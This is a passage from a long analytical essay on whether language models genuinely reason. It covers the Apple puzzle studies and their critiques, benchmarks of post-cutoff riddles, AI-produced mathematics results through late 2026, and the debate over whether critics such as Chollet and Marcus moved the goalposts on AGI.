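Lawsen also found that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Apple had tested six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, which can carry at most five pairs across under the rules. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that a boat with four or more seats can take any number of pairs, while a smaller boat with $k$ seats can take at most $2k-1$.

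Apple's revised version drops the larger sizes. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their finding still holds, because most of the models already failed with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which takes only 11 moves. That argument is fair for those models, but the finding wasn't true of reasoning models in general, even in 2025, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat boats in the re-run.

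Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. Despite its length, this solution is easy to find because the solver can repeatedly send two pairs over and bring one pair back, which keeps every actor with their agent. The hardest puzzles, with only four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, had shorter solutions but were difficult because hardly any sequence of moves works.

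### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. This shows that the models knew the procedure, but they could have learned it from any programming textbook, so it is weak evidence that they could solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

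If the models had already learned the algorithm for Hanoi, supplying it in Apple's experiment added nothing, which would explain why their scores stayed the same. Shojaee and colleagues answer this objection with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where supplying an algorithm didn't help either. But that algorithm tries every possible move and backs up whenever it gets stuck. It doesn't specify which move to make, so a model following it would still have to carry out the whole search. Neither puzzle shows what would happen if a model received a useful procedure that it hadn't already learned.

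The models' weakness was in carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, but newer models can handle longer procedures. GPT-5, released two months after Apple's paper, produced a valid 1,729-step plan for one of Corrêa and colleagues' elevator problems, nearly seven times as long as the eight-disc Hanoi solution. The published Hanoi re-runs are less informative about newer models. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) again found a limit of seven or eight discs, but it tested Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, which are both long out of date.

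Long tasks are still difficult for models in late 2026. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests models on 77 long command-line tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 41.6% of them. These tasks require many different skills, so the score is weak evidence about whether a model would lose its place in a procedure it knows.

### Small networks on the same puzzles

Apple compared LLMs only with other LLMs. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the same four puzzles. They used T5 with 60 million weights and GPT-2 with 124 million. Some networks started from random weights, and others from weights already trained on ordinary text. The training puzzles ranged in size from 1 to 7. Given a position and the goal, the network had to produce the next position on a shortest solution. In the tests, it worked from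 its own outputs until it reached the goal or failed.

| Puzzle | Best score, new puzzles of sizes 1–7 | Best score, sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 97.27% | 81.00% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.11% | 0% |
| Checker Jumping | 1.11% | 0.10% |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% |

In Blocks World, the T5 network learned from a few hundred small puzzles and still solved 75% of the puzzles with ten blocks. But it had first trained on ordinary text, and Mannem and colleagues credit that training with all 97 points. The closest thing to a successful specialist network was therefore a small language model with extra training.

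In Hanoi, the best network solved only one of nine test puzzles, and that one had a single disc and took one move. The few Checker Jumping puzzles solved were ones that started in the goal position. Mannem and colleagues explain the difference partly by how much the network must check. In Blocks World, it can tell whether a move is legal by looking at the top of a stack, whereas in River Crossing it must consider every passenger. They also point to errors building up over long solutions, but that can't explain failure with two discs, where the solution takes only three moves. A shortage of data is a more likely cause there, since only 33 Hanoi puzzles were left for training.

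*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) got better results with small networks that could store information in an external memory. They could solve Hanoi with somewhat more discs than they had trained on, but they generalised much further on other tasks, such as evaluating chains of logical operations. Both task-trained networks and LLMs struggle as solutions get longer, and the early SCAN networks failed at this too. The LLMs of 2025 still got much further in Hanoi than Mannem and colleagues' networks did, with no training on the puzzle beyond whatever their general data contained.

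### Accuracy on harder puzzles

Four puzzles are a small sample. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on 21 kinds of logic puzzle from a popular collection by Simon Tatham, each at four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0% |
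| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0% |

The steep fall in accuracy at the hardest level supports Apple's main observation with a much broader set of puzzles. Apple also reported that models wrote less as their accuracy collapsed, but all four models here wrote more on the hardest puzzles than on the normal ones. DeepSeek V3.2 went from about 27,000 tokens to 37,000 while its accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy can therefore collapse without a drop in output length. Stronger models have since replaced all four, so these figures don't show the difficulty at which current models' accuracy starts to fall steeply.

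### From a failure to "no real reasoning"

People who can reason also fail at planning puzzles, so these results don't establish the larger claim many people based on them, that models which fail in this way aren't reasoning at all. Marcus grants that many people go wrong on Hanoi with eight discs, and people also make mistakes on much smaller problems. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, with no more than five blocks, and 11 of them produced an invalid plan. Participants had practised on an example and stood to earn a bonus for a valid plan, according to an earlier report on the research, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023).

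Marcus replies that people invented computers because people make such mistakes, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That goal is reasonable, but a system can reason without being that reliable. A model that writes a program for 15 discs is also handing a tedious job to a computer, as Marcus says people do. Shojaee and colleagues object that tools can hide a lack of understanding, and compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The comparison works if the question is what a model can do unaided, which is what their test was meant to measure.

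Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, gave Marcus a better version of the argument, which is that the models' process is not logical, rather than that models have limits and people don't. The best evidence for this is the models' inconsistency. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the 50th with twelve, although the procedure is the same. Software executing the algorithm would not do that, but a bored person might. The inconsistency therefore rules out faithful execution of an algorithm but not less reliable reasoning.

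Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of both PlanBench studies and a critic of LLM planning, takes a position between these two. In a message that Marcus quotes, he says reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches. This would explain why the models of 2025 did well on puzzles up to a certain size and then failed, and why the limit has moved as models have improved. If he is right, there will always be some size at which a model working without tools breaks down.

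## Puzzles and mathematics problems newer than the training data

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, but they can check whether a puzzle was written after that data ends. A model whose training data ends in April 2026 can't have memorised the answer to a puzzle written that June. This check works even if the puzzle and its solution are online, whereas ARC's hidden test sets depend on secrecy.

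A new puzzle may still be solvable by an old method, or it may be an old puzzle in new words. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date. The puzzle is only useful as a check for a short time, because the next generation of models will probably train on it.

Open mathematics problems are a stricter test, because no one has found an answer that could leak into the training data.

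### Riddles posted after the cutoff

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists post riddles, ciphers, wordplay and logic puzzles for each other. The person who posts a puzzle nearly always knows the answer and marks the reply that gets it right.

The researchers tested nine models, without tools, on 255 of the puzzles that need no pictures. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best with 74.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.1%. One riddle that only GPT-6.1 Sol solved asks for a word that starts with a limit, ends with something unlit and has "what's done" in the middle. The answer is "infinite": "inf" is a kind of lower limit in mathematics, "nite" is night, and "fini" means finished. Opus answered "unlimited", which has a similar meaning but doesn't contain the required parts.

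The full collection has 254 puzzles posted on or after 1 May 2026. The models attempted 255 puzzles, but only 56 of them were from this group. The table compares scores on those 56 with scores on puzzles from 2020 or earlier.

| Model | 2020 or earlier | From May 2026 | Stated training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7% | 66.7% | April 2026 or earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 56.0% | April 2026 or earlier |
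| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 53.5% | April 2026 or earlier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 53.6% | April 2026 or earlier |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9% | 36.5% | April 2026 or earlier |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.6% | 19.6% | April 2026 or earlier |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 60.7% | June 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5% | 32.0% | June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7% | 33.9% | June 2026 |

Every model did worse on the new puzzles. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the old puzzles were in the models' training data or because the new ones are harder. There are so few new puzzles that only the drops for Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 are clearly larger than chance would produce. Two of those three models have training cutoffs in June, so their training data may have included the new puzzles, yet their scores still fell steeply. This suggests that harder puzzles explain at least part of the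 drop.

Another result counts against memorisation. The researchers gave GPT-6.1 a separate set of 100 puzzles that come with pictures, but withheld the pictures. If the model had memorised the old puzzles, it should have solved a larger share of them than of the new ones from the text alone. It solved 25.5% of the 49 oldest puzzles and 31.6% of the 20 newest, though these groups are small.

When judging novelty, the remaining score matters more than the size of the drop. GPT-6.1 solved two-thirds of the puzzles created after its training data ended. The genres are old, and a model trained on thousands of riddles can learn how riddles work, but the people who solve them on the website are familiar with the genres too.

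Every model failed on 17 of the 193 puzzles for which all nine runs finished without a technical error. Many of the 17 hide information in how the text is presented, while ordinary riddles were mostly easy for the best models. Judging by their post numbers, most of the 17 had been online for years, so a model can fail to reproduce an answer that is on the web. Some of the 17 may also be unfair. The official answer to one riddle, about what is gone before you know it yet goes on and on, is "pi/pie", but both leading models answered "time", which many people would accept. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer.

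### The mathematics specialists of 2024

Specialized systems for mathematics existed before general models became good at it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, solves geometry problems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. It combines a conventional program with a neural network. The program uses fixed rules to deduce everything it can from a figure. If that doesn't solve the problem, the network suggests adding something to the figure, such as a point or a circle.

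For example, suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. The network might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

AlphaGeometry's network started from random weights and trained on 100 million artificial examples. A program made these by drawing random figures, deducing facts about them and recording the proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. Someone first had to translate each problem into a small formal language for points, lines and circles. That language can't express geometric inequalities or problems about counting figures, which rules out about a quarter of the Olympiad's geometry problems. It can't express the algebra problems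 either.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, covers far more. It uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game, in the style of AlphaZero. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a step in Lean, and a complete proof is a win. DeepMind started with a pre-trained language model and trained it to prove tens of millions of Lean statements, which another model had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language.

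AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated them by hand into formal mathematical language. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved another. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

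Nobody had seen those problems before, so the specialist systems also solved new puzzles in that sense. AlphaProof can attempt any statement that can be written in Lean, which makes it much less narrow than AlphaZero's chess network. But it can't accept a problem in plain English or solve a riddle.

### A gold medal from plain text

A year later, general reasoning models did better without the translation. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, in an announcement quoted on Willison's blog, reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It worked from the official problem statements in the same two sessions as the contestants, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also solved five, and the Olympiad's own graders marked its work.

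Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, not a narrow method built for the task. The Olympiad problems were new, but the models had practised mathematics and developers had prepared for this type of problem. Google said it had given Gemini a selection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions.

If AlphaProof finishes a proof, Lean guarantees that it is correct, but somebody has to check a proof written in English. Models can now write both kinds. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in the summer of 2026, an internal model found solutions to ten research problems and later rewrote each argument in Lean. This general model used Lean, which AlphaProof could not work without, to check its arguments.

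### Four thousand open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions, even if these are secret until the contest, whereas research problems have none unless they are wrongly listed as open. In October 2025, GPT-5 found existing solutions in the literature to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The website that listed the problems as open had missed these solutions, and OpenAI's Kevin Weil mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls the backlash in its report on a real solution from May 2026, to the problem of how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics.

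On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, each with a solution or some progress. Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

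The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Skeptics can fairly point to the other 91%, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow also stresses in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), although he says nobody in his field will forget the day of the release. The low rate shows that the model can't be relied on to solve any particular open problem. It is weaker evidence about whether the model can solve new problems at all, because mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, and any given mathematician would have failed on most of them too.

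Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two. Checking a proof in Lean catches this kind of error, and OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs, but not all.

Models available to the public have produced such results too. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Researchers had sought a faster method for decades. The three credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, and describe their own part as checking the argument and making it clearer.

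### A proof that two formulas differ in difficulty

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of the same result, VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had posed the problem in the late 1970s. It concerns two formulas for turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a 2×2 table, they are:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = ad - bc, \qquad \operatorname{perm}\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = ad + bc$$

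The first is the determinant and the second is the permanent. Both are calculated from an $n \times n$ table by choosing $n$ entries, one from each row and each column, in every possible way and multiplying the entries in each choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

A 20×20 table has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products, far too many to work out one by one. The determinant can be found faster because subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change it. For example, the table with rows 1 2 and 3 4 has determinant 4 − 6 = −2. Subtracting three times the first row from the second leaves the rows 1 2 and 0 −2, and the determinant is still −2. Repeating this step fills half the table with zeros, which makes the determinant easy to calculate. The whole method takes roughly $n^3$ steps for an $n \times n$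 table, or several thousand for a 20×20 table.

The shortcut fails for the permanent, which the subtraction changes from 4 + 6 = 10 to −2. The best known methods take around $2^n$ steps. Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication is efficient. "Efficient" means taking fewer operations than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$ or $n^{10}$. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas with an efficient method of this kind. VNP appears to be a larger class, and the permanent is among its hardest members. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that determining whether the permanent has an efficient method would therefore settle whether the two classes are the same.

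Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations for large $n$, where $c$ is a positive constant. With logarithms to base 2, $2^{\log n} = n$, so

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = \left(2^{\log n}\right)^{c(\log n)^{1/3}} = n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

The exponent on the right grows with $n$, so the count eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$, as Valiant conjectured. But the exponent grows very slowly. The factor $(\log n)^{1/3}$ is 2 when $n$ is 256, and reaches 10 only when $n$ has about 300 digits. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are still a major advance. In more than forty years, nobody had proved a bound for the permanent that grows faster than $n^2 \log n$, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元.

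### How new was the method?

A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found, but it might have assembled one from familiar parts. The day after the two proofs appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave his first impression of them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both seem to begin with a difficult step that compresses or shortens the computation, and both end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

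Diagonalization produces something that is missing from a list by making it differ from every item in turn:

```
Item 1:   0  1  1  0
Item 2:   1  1  0  0
Item 3:   0  0  1  1
Item 4:   1  0  1  0

New:      1  0  0  1
```

The new row differs from item 1 in its first digit, from item 2 in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be any of the four. Georg Cantor used this argument in 1891 to show that some infinities are larger than others. In a proof about computation, the list contains all the small calculations, and the new item is something that none of them can compute.

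The end of the proof was therefore already in textbooks, and the compression step seems to be the new part. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Aaronson notes that neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the best-known plan for this problem, which relies on advanced algebra and geometry. A system that could only extend published work would probably have tried that plan. But two companies' models independently reached similar arguments, so the existing literature may have made their approach easier to find than anyone had realised.

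One proof from the October release, which settles the Unique Games Conjecture, looks less like earlier work. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Proofs in this area depend on codes, which are ways of writing down information so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career, found that the AI's proof used a bizarre new code, built recursively, instead of either of the two she expected. She called it "some alien craziness" in messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She also found the paper almost impossible to read without an AI's help, and still thinks there may be a more natural proof. These were one expert's reactions on the first evening, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that AI only rearranges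 what mathematicians have already written.

Skeptics can still argue that some problems need ideas of a kind AI won't have. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. He admits in the same post that in 2022 he failed to foresee AI finding proofs at all, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. No human has solved P versus NP either, so for now it can't be used to show a difference between people and models.

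### Does success in mathematics carry over?

A more practical objection is that mathematics suits these models unusually well. A program can check a proof or a numerical answer, so developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward every success without paying anyone to grade them. AlphaProof was trained this way, and reasoning models also train on checkable problems. If this training explains the models' success, that success may not extend to work that no program can grade.

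Wei had presented the Olympiad result as progress on hard-to-verify tasks. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* asked since when mathematical proofs counted as such tasks. The objection is partly right, because checking an Olympiad proof is much easier than judging a business plan. But a proof in plain language cannot be checked automatically, and research proofs are even harder to grade. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

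Tests also tend to use problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a set of open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but only ones whose solutions a program can verify. Automatic checking is a sensible way to test many models cheaply, but it leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

GPT-6.1 solved 84.3% of the riddles in Puzzling-Bench and 75.0% of the mathematics puzzles, which is some evidence that the skill carries over beyond mathematics. But riddles also have short, definite answers, so these scores are weak evidence about work that doesn't have such answers.

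## Whether the critics moved the goalposts

By late 2026, language models had passed many tests that critics once faulted them for failing, including ARC's grid puzzles and its games without instructions. Most of those critics still deny that the models are generally intelligent. Opponents accuse the critics of moving the goalposts, or replacing a test of intelligence once a machine has passed it.

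The complaint that critics move the goalposts is much older than language models. In *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who answered each new success by saying it wasn't real thinking. People now call this the AI effect. In the same year, Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later said he had defined intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet, a definition no machine could ever meet.

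### What chess was supposed to show

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, but it could only play chess.

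The usual reply is that chess mattered only as a sign of wider ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere. IBM's engineers gave Deep Blue its search method and much of its chess knowledge, so its skill showed little about what else it could learn.

That reply is right, but it sounds like an excuse from anyone who had earlier said the opposite. Hofstadter had done so, and he admitted his mistake. In 1996, after Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

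### How to judge the charge

Critics have moved the goalposts only if they changed a standard they had set themselves. A critic who calls a test sufficient for general intelligence has agreed to accept any machine that passes it. Calling the test necessary only commits a critic to rejecting machines that fail, just as requiring drivers to have good eyesight doesn't promise a licence to everyone who has it. Many critics make neither claim and treat a test as one piece of evidence.

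A critic who predicts that LLMs will need ten years to pass a test, and sees one pass after two years, was wrong about the pace of progress. But the critic may have kept the same view of what passing would mean, in which case they did not move the goalposts.

### Chollet before and after o3

In a 2019 paper, François Chollet rejected skill at a task as a measure of intelligence and anticipated the charge that critics had moved the goalposts. In his view, the AI effect comes from confusing the intelligence of the people who write a chess program with the program they produce. He offered ARC as a better test, though he considered it imperfect and expected to revise it. He said a program with human-level skill at ARC should be able to learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations.

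By mid-2024, Chollet thought the industry's focus on LLMs was a mistake. He said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026, and *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cited it nine days later. By then the remark was two years old, and Chollet had changed his forecast.

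The best evidence against Chollet comes from a June 2024 interview, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a model that matched the average person on ARC within a year would be AGI. Chollet said it quite possibly would, but that he would rather see the result from a model trained only on the basic knowledge that ARC assumes.

Six months later, OpenAI's o3 far surpassed earlier models on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024), called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He said o3 adapted to new tasks in a way no GPT model had, and that everyone would have to update their intuitions. But he wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He predicted it would score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, and the version OpenAI released scored about 3%.

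So Chollet did set a standard in June that he did not apply in December. The case against him is weaker because he hedged his answer to Patel and o3 did not meet the condition he attached to it, since OpenAI had trained o3 on a vast amount of text and on most of ARC's public training puzzles. He also made a prediction to support his new position, and it was correct.

ARC Prize's choice of words also makes its record look better. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) describes reasoning systems as a new technology, on a par with the invention of LLMs. Chollet was right that LLMs would not solve ARC if reasoning models count as something new. If they are LLMs with extra training, he was right only about LLMs without that training, a narrower claim that GPT-4o's 5% score on ARC-AGI-1 supports.

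### A criterion that expects new tests

When o3's results came out, Chollet also wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Under this general criterion, publishing a harder benchmark after each success does not move the goalposts, because the criterion calls for it. ARC Prize describes its method as improving the tests until no such gap remains.

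The criterion has an obvious weakness, since no score can ever satisfy it. Somebody has to search for a suitable task and fail, and there is no set length for the search. Still, anyone can challenge a critic to produce such a task. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh says he would eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't, but an actual example would be more convincing.

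ARC Prize's next benchmark will make it harder to meet Chollet's criterion that tasks be easy for ordinary people. In September 2026 ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design. Ordinary people don't find it easy to improve AI systems, and most seldom invent anything. The criterion will have worked as intended if they can still do the new tasks easily. If the tasks are hard for people too, ARC Prize will have given up the criterion, and failing them won't show that a model falls short of an ordinary person.

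### What ARC Prize expected from its games

In December 2025, nine months before models began to max out ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said it expected the games to require new ideas, including a way to separate a model's reasoning from its knowledge. It said machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations were "well within the realm of science fiction".

It is hard to say whether the first of these predictions failed. Astra reached 99.9% the following September, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the model works, so outsiders can't tell if it contains a new idea. This also makes the prediction too easy to defend, because ARC Prize could credit any success to an undisclosed idea. ARC Prize could have made the prediction testable by listing the methods that would not be enough.

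ARC Prize hypothesized that people would continue to need fewer actions than AI, a claim specific enough to test. Astra's results refuted it, and ARC Prize itself reported this.

ARC Prize appears to have kept its main position, that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. It says it made this clear at the launch, and it repeated the point when Astra came close to a perfect score. Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. ARC Prize had never called the test sufficient, although putting "AGI" in the benchmark's name encourages people to think it is.

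Before models did well at the games, a user in the futurist forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that high scores would come, that Chollet would say companies had gamed the test, and that he would then release ARC-AGI-4. The high scores came, and ARC-AGI-4 is on its way. But ARC Prize called Astra's result a milestone worth celebrating, and Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward. He said progress was twice as fast as he had expected, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

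### Marcus and the training distribution

Gary Marcus dates his main argument to 1998, when he was studying much smaller networks. He trained them to copy binary numbers, but used only even numbers, which end in 0. Then he tested them on odd ones:

```
Training:   0010 → 0010     0100 → 0100     1010 → 1010
Test:       1111 → ?
```

People answer 1111, but the network answers 1110 because the correct last digit was 0 in all its training examples. Each output digit has its own weights, so learning to copy the first three digits doesn't help the network copy the fourth. Marcus concluded that such networks generalise within the range of their training data but not beyond it.

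Barrett and colleagues found much the same in 2018, when their matrix-solving network's accuracy fell almost to chance on shades outside its training range. The argument has therefore held up well for task-trained networks. It is harder to test on LLMs, because outsiders don't know what the models trained on. If an LLM solves a strange puzzle, a critic can always suppose that something similar was in the data. ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made its hidden games unlike the public ones, which is a reasonable attempt to get around this problem.

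Marcus has also made narrower claims, which are easier to check. In 2022 he and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about lists of questions that GPT models got wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* points out that later versions soon got most of them right. Marcus replied that the models still had the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world. His reply was consistent with his earlier view, but it meant that the lists had only illustrated the problem, not tested for it. A critic who publishes failures as evidence of a deep flaw should count their disappearance as some evidence against that flaw.

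In February 2025, Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. By pure scaling, he means making models and their training data larger without adding anything else. In a March 2025 survey that Voss cites, 76% of 475 AI researchers also thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI.

Later reasoning models don't refute Marcus on this point, since they rely on reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning as well as size. But by then, many of his opponents weren't defending pure scaling either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls naming four sources of progress in March 2025: larger-scale training on text, reinforcement learning, more computation at test time, and software that lets a model act as an agent.

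### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has at least put a criterion in writing. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on ten tasks. Brundage bet that AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

- Four are tasks that an ordinary adult might manage: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
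- Two need an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Four are at the limit of what the best people can do: books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage stands to lose $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. A bettor who cared only about the money should accept Brundage's terms only if the chance of winning is at least 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. But both men will donate their stake whatever happens, so the result only decides who chooses the charity.

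Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They did not say that fewer would be evidence against it, and that claim would have been hard to defend, because nearly every human would also fall short of eight. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so an AI must also do at least two of the hardest four to win.

That matters because Marcus also uses the list to answer claims that AGI has arrived. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. If he is right, nobody has won the bet yet. But of the ten failures, only those on the four tasks that ordinary adults can do would show that Astra lacks general intelligence.

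Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts with this list. Forrester says he helped write a published definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the bet, which includes several tasks that look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint about the tasks is fair, but the bet came ten months before the definition, which dates from October 2025, so Marcus was returning to an older standard.

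The bet has a year left to run, and a panel of judges will decide it. Some of its tasks look closer to being achieved than Marcus's remark suggests. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games quickly, but those are small turn-based puzzles and the bet covers almost any video game. Models have converted many of their own proofs into Lean, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 published papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs that VP ≠ VNP appeared after Marcus wrote, and the judges may have to decide whether mathematics of that importance counts as a Nobel-level discovery.

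The terms also set the rules for harnesses in advance. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a single system to a task, using up to roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

Marcus's short-term forecast did well. *2025 in AI predictions* records his prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. By his own count, no system had managed any of them eight months after that deadline.

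### Could Astra have proved Marcus wrong?

About a month before Astra's release, Marcus suggested in *Two critical updates re* that it might be merely incremental. When it came out, he revised his opinion, calling it impressive and saying that several reports suggested a genuine advance. But he also called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because Astra had kept track of ARC-AGI-3's games in a compact symbolic notation, and he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade.

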